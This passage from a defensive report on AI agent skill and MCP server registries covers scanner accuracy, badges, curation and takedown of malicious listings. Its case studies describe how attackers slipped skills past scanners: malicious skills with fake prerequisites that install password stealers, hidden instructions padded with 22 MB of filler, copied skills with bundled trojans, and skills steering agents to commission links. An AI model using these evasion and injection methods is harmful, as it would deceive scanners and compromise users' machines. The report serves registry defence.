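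|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% |
| Pattern scanner | 22% | 5% |

About 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged still warranted review. This percentage applies to a pool of 276 skills whose files exactly matched an older archive, so it may not hold for skills that change often.

Majority vote is a poor way to combine the scanners because they look for different things. In Koc and colleagues' data, a single scanner accounted for 81.9% of the flagged skills, and all three agreed on only 0.69% of the registry. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 14. A rule that blocked only what all three flagged would therefore have let through at least 192 of the 206. ClawScan takes the scanners' results into account, so its verdict isn't an independent standard, but the gap is too wide for that to explain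 it.

**Scanners for server code.** Kraishan measured precision, the share of alerts that are correct, for the scanner used in the census of MCP servers. One person checked 294 alerts, 42 from each of seven classes, and found 165 correct, a pooled precision of 0.56. The same person checked 120 files in which the scanner had flagged nothing and found a real problem in two.

| What the alert concerns | Precision |
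|---|---|
| A dependency not fixed to a version | 0.93 |
| A user's credential forwarded to another service | 0.79 |
| A server that accepts connections without a login | 0.71 |
| A web request to an unchecked address | 0.71 |
| A password or key handled carelessly | 0.38 |
| Broader access than the tool needs | 0.24 |
| Outside text that could become a command | 0.17 |

The scanner does well when the evidence is on one line, as with a missing version number. To detect command injection, it would have to trace text through the program to see whether it reaches the command line, which pattern matching can't do. Kraishan suggests letting alerts from the precise classes block a release automatically, and using another program to trace the data behind alerts from the imprecise classes before a person sees them.

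The pooled figure gives each class equal weight, although some are far more common than others. Weighting each class by the number of servers it affected gives a precision of about 0.68. Because the pooled figure depends on the mix of classes, a registry should ask for the precision of each class.

### Why most flagged listings are harmless

Suppose a registry has 20,000 listings and 1% of them are malicious. Its scanner, which is better than any in the table above, detects 95% of malicious listings and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones.

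1. There are 200 malicious listings. The scanner flags 190 and misses 10.
2. There are 19,800 harmless listings. The scanner flags 5% of them, which is 990.
3. The review team receives 1,180 flagged listings, and 190 of them are malicious. That is about 16%.

Five out of six flagged listings are harmless, even though the scanner classifies 95% of listings correctly. Harmless listings are so much more common than malicious ones that a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among the malicious ones. An operator who automatically removed every flagged listing would remove 990 harmless ones.

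The measured scanners would leave the team with harder jobs. The last column assumes that a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each flagged listing and works 40 hours a week.

| Scanner | Flagged listings | Malicious ones among them | Malicious ones missed | Weeks for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The imagined scanner | 1,180 | 190 (16%) | 10 | 7 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' system | 1,820 | 170 (9%) | 30 | 11 |
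| Cisco, November settings | About 11,100 | 183 (under 2%) | 17 | 69 |
| Cisco, August settings | About 220 | 5 (2%) | 195 | Under 2 |

The last row is the dangerous one for a busy team, because nearly all the malicious listings are still online but the short queue makes the registry look healthy.

The 1% is an assumption, and the real share varies widely. *ToxicSkills*, by the security company Snyk, reports that human reviewers confirmed 76 of 3,984 skills as malicious, or 1.9%. Snyk's scan had found critical issues in 534 skills, so at most one in seven of those was confirmed malicious. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, cites Bitdefender's count of about 17% in the first weeks of OpenClaw's skill platform. ClawHub's own automated verdicts in May give a share of 0.3%.

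If 17% of listings were malicious, about 80% of the imagined scanner's flags would be correct, compared with about 5% if only 0.3% of listings were malicious. The scanner becomes less useful as a registry gets cleaner, which is also when reviewers are most likely to start approving flagged listings out of habit.

A second check on the flagged listings helps. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first scanner's, about 230 listings would still be flagged and 78% of them would be malicious, but it would wrongly clear ten malicious listings that the first scanner had caught. Real scanners' mistakes are partly related, so the actual gain would be smaller.

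Comparing a flagged skill with its surrounding GitHub project is a good second check. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 skills that two scanners had both flagged and had a language model judge whether each one made sense in its repository. Only 15 still looked suspicious. Two people inspected 18 of the flagged repositories and found nothing malicious. Each check cost about one US cent, so checking the 1,180 flagged listings would cost about $12. However, the sample is too small to show how many real attacks this check would miss, and an attacker can build a convincing repository or copy one.

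### TrojanPony and its three passes

An attacker did copy them in the TrojanPony campaign, which the security firm AIR disclosed on 26 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attacker had been publishing "improved" versions of popular skills and plugins on GitHub since July. The copies worked like the originals apart from their hidden payload, so users had little reason to suspect them.

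Each copy included a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++ and a malicious file that the updater loaded. On Windows machines, loading the file installed a trojan that weakened the built-in antivirus and downloaded a program to steal passwords and other credentials.

AIR counted 487 affected repositories. Of these, 413 were GitHub forks, or copies, of the malicious projects, and they remained after the original attacker's account had gone. Another 51 related to a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, 20 belonged to a real developer whose access token the attacker had stolen, and three offered fraudulent AI desktop applications.

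One of the fake skills was still on skills.sh on 29 November, three days after the disclosure. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that the page showed an install command and a "PASS" from each of three auditors: Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk.

The published accounts don't specify exactly what each auditor examined. The malicious code was in compiled program files, while the instructions described a skill that did what it promised. The Chinese news outlet IT之家 reported in *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) that nobody had ever submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal. It seems likely that the audits covered the text and scripts, and that none of them properly examined the bundled programs or watched them run on Windows.

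The three passes therefore added little to one another. If three auditors all leave out the program files, their agreement is not evidence about those files. The repository check would probably have missed the problem too, because a copied project includes the original's documentation and code.

A registry could have caught this kind of attack with two fairly simple rules. The first is to hold any skill that contains a compiled program until someone has examined the program. In ClawHub's May snapshot, only about a fifth of skills came with extra files of any kind, so the rule would probably delay few honest authors. The second is to compare each new skill with popular ones and, when its text nearly matches another author's, show a reviewer what the copy adds.

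Scanning also has a weakness that better coverage won't remove. Constantin reports that three weeks before AIR's demonstration with the replaced web page, the security company Trail of Bits bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners built into the major skill registries. Trail of Bits explained that the scanner stays the same while the attacker revises the package until it passes. Registries can limit how often new accounts resubmit packages, and they can have a person review repeated near-identical submissions.

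### How to word a badge

A visitor about to install a skill will probably read "pass" as a judgment of the skill, although it is only the result of a test. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *analyzing-supply-chain-malware-artifacts* (2026), an audit page on skills.sh, is a confusing example. It shows "Pass" and a risk level of "SAFE" next to labels for prompt injection and external downloads. According to the text below, the skill contacts npm and PyPI and reads outside files in which someone could hide instructions. These notes are sensible and describe a limited risk, so "safe" is not an accurate summary of them.

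Xiong and Zhang recommend that a registry show which version a review covered, what evidence it used, its date, and whether the result came from a check of the metadata, an automated scan or a person. A badge for a skill like the TrojanPony copy might then read:

> An automated scan of version 1.0.0 on 26 November 2026 found nothing suspicious in the instructions and scripts. The scan did not cover two program files. Nobody has run or reviewed this skill.

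Visitors may not read all of it, so the short label matters most. "Scanned, nothing found" is a weaker claim than "passed", and "partly scanned" would have been even better for this skill. A neutral colour is also less misleading than a green tick.

A badge showing that a listing passed a scan should apply to one exact set of files, identified by a digest, and disappear when those files change. If a scan is pending or fails to finish, the page should show that status in the same place and at the same size as the badge. When outsiders report a listing as malicious, the operator should suspend the badge while it investigates, because a pass from before the report could mislead users.

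### Stars, downloads and search rank

Most listings have no useful public feedback. On ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of skills had neither stars nor comments. Where counts exist, they predict safety only weakly.

Kraishan found essentially no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of problems in its code. A server with 1,000 stars had about a fifth of the odds of a serious finding that a server with none had, after adjustment for code size, age and a few other features. But popular servers tend to have more code, and more code means more findings. Among the most popular tenth of servers, 7.5% had a serious finding, the lowest share of any tenth. The highest share, 18.6%, was in the second-least popular tenth, and the tenths between them followed no clear order.

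Those findings mostly concern careless code. The census didn't test whether popular publishers are more honest, so a registry can't use it to justify trusting popular publishers more. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 16% of skills.sh skills with over 1,000 installs were flagged by at least one scanner, compared with 19% of all skills there. Given the false-alarm rates above, false alarms could easily account for that small difference.

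Attackers can also buy or fake popularity. According to IT之家, five of the TrojanPony repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and the researchers suspect someone inflated the number. ThreatRoundup reports that 50 automated accounts had forked the fake game. Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* describes a separate campaign aimed at cryptocurrency users, which used inflated stars, forks, ratings and downloads. On VirusTotal, some of the campaign's files had votes marking them as harmless and comments calling them "safe". Check Point Research thinks networks of fake accounts were the likely source. These are security firms' judgements, but the cases closely resemble one another.

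Genuine stars can mislead too. The TrojanPony attacker used the stolen token to take over repositories, one of which had 3,300 stars, presumably all earned by the real developer.

A "verified" mark means different things on different sites. It may mean that the publisher controls an account or, in Stacklok's case, that a project meets standards for activity and documentation. Operators should state the specific fact in the mark, as in "publisher controls example.com".

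Ranking search results by a weak signal, such as star counts, gives that signal a strong influence on which listings get chosen. If a registry sorts by stars, as GitHub planned to, inflated counts move a listing towards the top, where people and models are most likely to choose it. Zenity Labs found the hostile Paperclip skills still trending on skills.sh on 1 August.

Operators can make better use of popularity by having people review the most popular listings first. On ClawHub, the most-downloaded 1% of skills, about 650, accounted for 21% of all downloads. A small team could examine those by hand. Operators could also require a human check before any listing enters a trending list, which would add perhaps a few dozen reviews a week. An attacker who faked downloads would then get their skill reviewed sooner. Operators could rank search results by how well each listing matches the request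 and use popularity only to break ties among listings that someone has reviewed.

### Open or curated

The argument for curation is that someone reviews servers before users see them. In OX Security's test, GitHub's managed registry was the only one of 11 marketplaces reported to have blocked the malicious server. A short list also makes slow checks practical. Testing each server in a sandbox for five minutes takes about 17 hours in total for 200 servers, but about 4,200 hours for 50,000. Curators also have a reason to remove mistakes quickly, because their name is on the selection.

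The main argument against curation is the staff time it requires. The official registry gained about 460 servers a day between August and October. At half an hour per server, reviewing them would take nearly 30 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, not counting updates. At that scale, curators would either stop reviewing or only glance at the first page.

Review delays harm users as well as publishers. If a security fix waits a week for approval, everyone stays on the vulnerable version for that week. Operators can shorten the wait for small changes from established publishers, but an attacker who steals one of those publishers' accounts would get the same shorter wait.

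Curators also decide whose tools users see, and their criteria can exclude honest newcomers. Half of the servers that Kraishan scanned had no stars, so requiring a minimum number would exclude them regardless of quality and reward those who buy stars. A company that runs a directory may also compete with some of the applicants. Publishing the criteria, giving reasons for refusals and letting someone else hear appeals would reduce these problems, but would also take staff time.

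Approval can make users less careful. The maintainers who approved AIR's skill could see only the harmless version of the page it relied on, but their approval gave anyone who installed the skill later more reason to trust it.

For most operators, the best arrangement is probably an open catalogue with a smaller reviewed collection inside it. Anyone can publish to the catalogue after automatic checks, and people can find an unreviewed listing by searching for its name. General searches, recommendations and results given to agents draw on the reviewed collection first. The operator keeps that collection small enough for its reviewers to recheck every listing that changes, and expands it only when there are more reviewers.

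## Withdrawing a malicious listing and warning its users

Review will miss some malicious listings, and an operator who finds one late has to deal with copies as well. ThreatRoundup reported that the TrojanPony files outlasted the attacker's account. A registry can hide its listing in seconds, but reaching the aggregators that copied the record takes longer, and the registry usually doesn't know who installed the software.

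### The procedure in order

Suppose someone takes over the GitHub account of the tide server's developer on a Monday and publishes version 1.1.1, which steals passwords. Withdrawing that version takes eight steps, and the registry's staff can't do all of them alone.

| Step | Who can act | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive the report | Anyone can report; a named person on duty answers | The report, its time, the version, and the address the file came from |
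| 2. Confirm it | Registry staff, with outside researchers if necessary | Copies of the record and files, their digests, and the test results |
| 3. Hide the listing | Registry staff, or the publisher | Who changed the status, when, and why |
| 4. Stop new installs | The registry if it holds the files; otherwise npm, PyPI or the remote server's hosting company | Each request and reply, and the time when a test install first failed |
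| 5. Notify aggregators | Registry staff; each aggregator removes its own copy | The time of each notice and reply |
| 6. Warn those who installed it | Client makers, and registries that keep install records | How many people received the warning, and how the sender chose them |
| 7. Block resubmission | Registry staff | The accounts, file digests, package names and hosts on the block list |
| 8. Publish what happened | The registry, together with any client maker involved | The full timeline and every later correction |

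Staff should save the evidence before they hide the listing, because npm may delete the package within the hour. If an abuse report includes evidence that others can reproduce, such as a file that contacts a known criminal server, pausing installs makes sense while the analysis continues. A competitor could file false reports to trigger a pause, so the pause needs a time limit and a person who can lift it.

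An operator confirming that a listing is malicious also has to establish which copy is malicious. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) reported the next day that the file was on Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. It also named the Anthropic employee who owned the listing there, but said OpenSourceMalware did not know how the attack had happened.

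Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reported instead that the attacker had used a stolen credential to put the file directly on the cache from which Cursor served extensions, and that Open VSX had never held the malware. If so, removing the listing from Open VSX would have protected nobody. An operator can avoid this mistake by downloading the same version from the source and from each copy, then comparing the digests.

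### What the official registry removes

The official Model Context Protocol registry's moderation policy covers illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. Under the policy, illegal content includes obscene material, copyright violations and hacking tools. Its examples of spam include one server submitted under many names and a server that only returns marketing text.

The maintainers don't remove duplicates, adult content, or buggy or vulnerable servers, so a serious flaw in a non-malicious server isn't grounds for withdrawing it. If it were, the maintainers would have to judge thousands of findings, and the scanner in Kraishan's census was right only a little more than half the time. Withdrawing a useful server over a flaw that affects a few configurations would also harm people who run it safely.

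But users get no warning either. A registry could keep the listing and show the published advisory beside it, along with the affected versions and the first fixed version. The policy instead leaves such decisions to subregistries.

When the maintainers remove a server, they set its status to "deleted" but leave its metadata readable through the registry's interface, so that aggregators can learn the server was removed and researchers can study how it was described. In extreme cases, for example when the metadata is unlawful, the maintainers may overwrite or erase it. Model Context Protocol's *Admin Operations* limits the tools for making these changes to people with an administrator's account on the project's domain.

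Keeping a deleted listing's text public is risky if the text itself is the attack, because an agent that requests the server by name could still receive a description containing hostile instructions. The maintainers could reasonably treat such text as an extreme case. They would need to keep a private copy as evidence and replace the public one with a short notice.

A publisher who disagrees with a removal can open an issue on the registry's GitHub page, naming the server and explaining why it does not meet the criteria for removal. The policy sets no deadline for an answer.

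Since a code change in February 2026, which GitCode reproduces, anyone who can publish under a name can also withdraw one version of a server or all of them. The Model Context Protocol FAQ, which still says that publishers cannot delete a server, is out of date. In the tide example, staff or the developer could delete version 1.1.1 and leave 1.1.0 in place.

The change also made every status reversible. A publisher can reactivate a deleted listing, which clears any message attached to it. The published description mentions no exception for listings that a moderator deleted. Without one, the thief who still controls the developer's account could restore version 1.1.1 and erase the maintainers' warning. Other registries that run this software should test on a private copy whether a publisher can restore a listing that a moderator deleted, and should block the publisher's account before changing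 a malicious listing's status.

Model Context Protocol's guidance to aggregators is that the "deleted" status typically indicates a breach of the moderation policy. But publishers may also use it for harmless reasons, such as a change of brand, so an aggregator can't be sure why a server was deleted. A separate field with a fixed list of reasons (malware, spam, legal order, publisher's request) would let a client immediately stop a server that steals passwords while leaving a retired but harmless one running.

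### Why the registry cannot recall the copies

Most public registries serve their users directly, so a deletion takes effect wherever people install from. The MCP Registry mainly supplies other catalogues, each of which has to notice a deletion and act on it. A slow catalogue can keep offering malware for reasons the registry doesn't control. A member of the teams behind NuGet and the Visual Studio Marketplace, Microsoft's store for code-editor extensions, raised this problem early in the project in *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a public discussion on the registry's GitHub page.

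The maintainers replied that npm, PyPI and similar stores are responsible for removing the code because they host it. They called this thinking "perhaps naive / insufficient" and accepted that the registry probably needed some central control as well. They had no long-term staff for the work and hoped for an automated or community-run approach.

Their first argument is partly right for local servers. If npm deletes the tide server's package, the install command in every catalogue fails at once, even if the catalogue's copy of the record is old. But deleting the package doesn't affect copies already installed on people's machines, and a remote server has no package to delete.

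As a partial fix, the registry now automatically includes deleted entries when an aggregator requests everything updated since its last visit. But it now hides deleted servers from the ordinary list by default. An aggregator that downloads that list will keep the malicious listing indefinitely if it only adds and updates entries and never checks its own catalogue for ones that have disappeared from the list.

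### A worked timeline

The intervals in this example are invented. The thief publishes version 1.1.1 at 09:00 on Monday, and the registry marks it as deleted at 09:00 on Wednesday. An aggregator checks the registry every hour, and the client refreshes its gallery from the aggregator once a day. The client never checks servers it has already installed.

In the worst case, a client keeps a malicious listing for 25 hours after the registry deletes it. The aggregator checks the registry just before the deletion, so it shows the listing for another hour. The client copies the listing from the aggregator just before that hour ends and keeps it for another 24 hours.

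Suppose the registry also keeps a revocation list, a signed list of withdrawn versions, and sends each addition to aggregators and client makers within five minutes. The client makers pass it to their users' machines within another five minutes. Each client then removes the listing from its gallery, stops any installed copy and prevents it from restarting.

| Layer | Longest exposure since publication, with scheduled checks | With a pushed revocation list |
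|---|---|---|
| Registry | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Aggregator | 49 hours | 48 hours 5 minutes |
| Client's gallery | 73 hours | 48 hours 10 minutes |
| Installed copy | No limit | 48 hours 10 minutes |

The last row shows the largest gain. For the gallery, the list shortens the exposure by about a third, but earlier detection would shorten it more. If the registry had deleted the version after 12 hours, scheduled checks alone would have removed it from the gallery within 37 hours of publication.

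The last figure assumes the machine is online. A laptop switched off for a week needs to fetch the list before it starts any server. If it can't reach the list, it could use its last copy and show the user how old that copy is. The client should download the whole list and compare it with the installed servers locally, so that it never reveals to the registry what each person has installed.

Anyone who can add entries to a revocation list can disable a competitor's or a hospital's server on every connected machine, which makes the list a target for attackers. Two people should have to sign each addition, and each entry should name exact versions or digests. Companies may also want their own administrators to be able to override an entry. Stopping a malicious server doesn't undo the harm it has already done, and a server that steals passwords needs to run only once.

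### ClawHavoc

The first large test of these steps in a skill registry came in early 2026. According to Secure Blink, attackers uploaded the first malicious skills, at least 14 of them, to ClawHub on 27–29 January. By 1 February, the number of malicious skills across ClawHub and GitHub had passed 230. ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old publish skills.

Koi (2026), a security company, then audited all 2,857 skills in the marketplace. Its researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to help examine them and validated the findings himself. Koi identified 341 malicious skills and gave ClawHub the full list. Of these, 335 apparently belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

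The skills looked like useful tools. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 28 automatic updaters, along with 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own command-line program. Their documentation looked professional, but it had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install another program first. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which automated scanners couldn't open. Mac users got a command to paste into a terminal that installed Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and private files.

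The other six skills worked differently. Two of them contained a functioning market-search tool with one hostile line deep in the code. That line ran whenever the user searched, so someone who watched only the installation would have missed it.

The published totals differ, partly because researchers counted on different days.

| Source | Date of count | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Blink | 1 February 2026 | Over 230 packages, on ClawHub and GitHub |
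| Koi | 1–2 February | 341 of 2,857 |
| VPNCentral | 5 February | 1,184, from 12 accounts |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 of more than 10,700 |

The third figure comes from the Chinese security company Antiy, and VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives its date. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* includes skills that had already been removed from the platform. That may explain why Antiy's figure is higher than Koi's later total, though the two companies may also have defined "malicious" differently. One account had uploaded 677 of the 1,184 skills, so even a generous daily limit for new accounts would have slowed the campaign a good deal.

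No source gives a removal date for each skill. Antiy found 3,498 skills left on ClawHub after a mass removal and noted that the registry had hidden some malicious skills from search but missed others. VPNCentral also says many malicious skills were still live after the takedowns. Hiding a skill from search is only the third step of the procedure. Unless the registry also blocks the download, anyone who has the skill's name or an old link may still be able to install it.

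ClawHub changed its process within about a week. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenClaw added a way for users to report skills, which Secure Blink dates to 2–3 February. On 7 February (the date given in Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*), OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill. Under the new rules it set out, ClawHub blocks downloads of any skill the scan rates malicious, leaves suspicious ones up with a warning, and rescans every active skill daily. Publishers can appeal by email. OpenClaw also promised a formal process for security reports, with deadlines.

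Most ClawHavoc skills contained only a plain-language instruction and fetched the malware from elsewhere. The useful part of the new check for these skills was the language model that VirusTotal runs on each skill to look for outside downloads.

The check also creates a digest of each skill, but that digest is a poor way to block resubmission. ClawHub calculates it over a bundle that includes the publisher's details and the version history, so it changes if a banned attacker uploads the same files from a new account. A block list should hold a separate digest for each file, along with the outside addresses that the skill uses.

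### Whether removal became faster

Unit 42 looked at ClawHub again between February and May 2026, while the new scans were running, and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Fadilpašić (2026) reported Unit 42's findings on 25 June in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

On 17 May, an account published two of the five, which offered help with the trading site TradingView. They used the ClawHavoc template almost unchanged, with a false prerequisite and a command for Mac users to paste. The attacker had changed the server and the password-stealing program. ClawHub's automated audit passed one skill and gave no verdict on the other. More than 300 skills had used this pattern three and a half months earlier, so the registry had an unusually good example of what to search for.

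A third skill, `omnicogg`, hid its harmful instruction at the start of a README file and added 22 MB of filler, which can keep the file from being checked because many scanners skip files above a certain size. The security company JFrog disclosed the skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, at least six weeks later. JFrog's disclosure may never have reached the right person at ClawHub, which is a reason for operators to monitor researchers' publications as well as their own inbox. They should also hold any skill with a file too large to scan, since almost no legitimate README needs 22 MB.

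The last two skills contained no conventional malware. One posed as a neutral adviser on banks and brokers but made the agent recommend products through the publisher's commission links, which the publisher could change at any time. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency for a token that its operator had bought first at the lowest price. If a registry's rules mention only malware and spam, its operators would have to debate whether those rules cover either skill. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42's report and banned the accounts, though Unit 42 does not give the date.

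Cursor removed the tampered extension much faster. According to its *Security notice*, the extension was available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific Time on 29 October. Cursor also took the whole extension marketplace offline, checked the other extensions and rebuilt the store. It had the attacker's server shut down, which cut off the copies already running.

| Case | Exposure that the published dates support |
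|---|---|
| ClawHavoc, January–February 2026 | About five days from the first uploads to Koi's audit, then longer for skills that ClawHub missed |
| `omnicogg`, March–May 2026 | At least six weeks after public disclosure |
| TradingView skills, May–June 2026 | At most 39 days, if ClawHub had deleted them by the day of the news report |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor, October 2026 | About 11 hours |

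These cases don't establish a trend. Cursor runs both the marketplace and the editor, it was apparently already investigating an intrusion, and the attacker had replaced one of the marketplace's best-known extensions. ClawHub, by contrast, has to find an unknown skill among tens of thousands uploaded by strangers. The Paperclip and TrojanPony skills on skills.sh were not removed quickly either. Registries have added more automatic checks since February, but on this evidence malicious skills can still stay listed for weeks.

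### Telling users what to do

Cursor could warn people directly because it had records of who had requested the affected versions. It estimated that there were no more than 5,000 of them and contacted them by email and through notices in the editor. The official MCP Registry has no such records, so its operators depend on client makers to warn users. Client makers could have each client keep a local list of everything it has installed, with versions and digests.

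Cursor's notice is a good model. It gave the version and the hours of exposure, described what the extension did, and included a short test and clean-up scripts for Mac and Windows. Cursor warned that uninstalling might not be enough, because the extension had left separate scripts running that tried about once a minute to reopen a connection for the attacker. It also advised users to change their passwords and keys from a different, trusted machine. Victims of ClawHavoc needed similar advice, because deleting a skill does not delete the program its instructions led them to install.

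First notices are often incomplete. Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313, and its November account added 2.1.312. Someone who had the earlier version and read only the first notice could have thought they were safe. An operator who widens a warning has to send it to everyone newly included, rather than just edit the page.

### What registries could publish

The author of the early discussion also asked for a public log of deletions that others could follow without downloading the whole list. The maintainers thought it a reasonable addition, though nobody had designed one. An entry for the tide server might look like this, again with invented figures:

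```
Listing:           io.github.harbourlight/tides, version 1.1.1
Published:         Monday 09:00
First report:      Wednesday 05:00
Installs blocked:  Wednesday 09:00
Users warned:      Wednesday 15:00
Installs affected: at most 320 downloads; number of people unknown
Reason:            malware, published from a stolen account
Appeal:            none
```

Publishing a separate time for each stage shows where the delay occurred. In this case, the registry acted four hours after the first report, but the malware had gone unnoticed for 44 hours before that. Publishing only the response time would make the registry look quick, while publishing only the total would make it look slow even if its staff had done everything right. If registries published the median and longest times for each stage over a year, outsiders could compare registries of different sizes.

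A registry should define what its install counts measure. Cursor gave an upper limit on users, but a raw count may include many installs by one person or by automated systems. If a registry can't tell these apart, it should label the figure as a raw install count.

A removal log can harm honest publishers, because a mistaken malware label may damage their reputation for years. The registry should therefore keep reversed removals in the log and mark them as errors. These entries also help outsiders judge the registry's removal times. A registry can shorten those times by deleting more listings on weaker evidence, and the number of successful appeals is one of the few public signs that it has done so.
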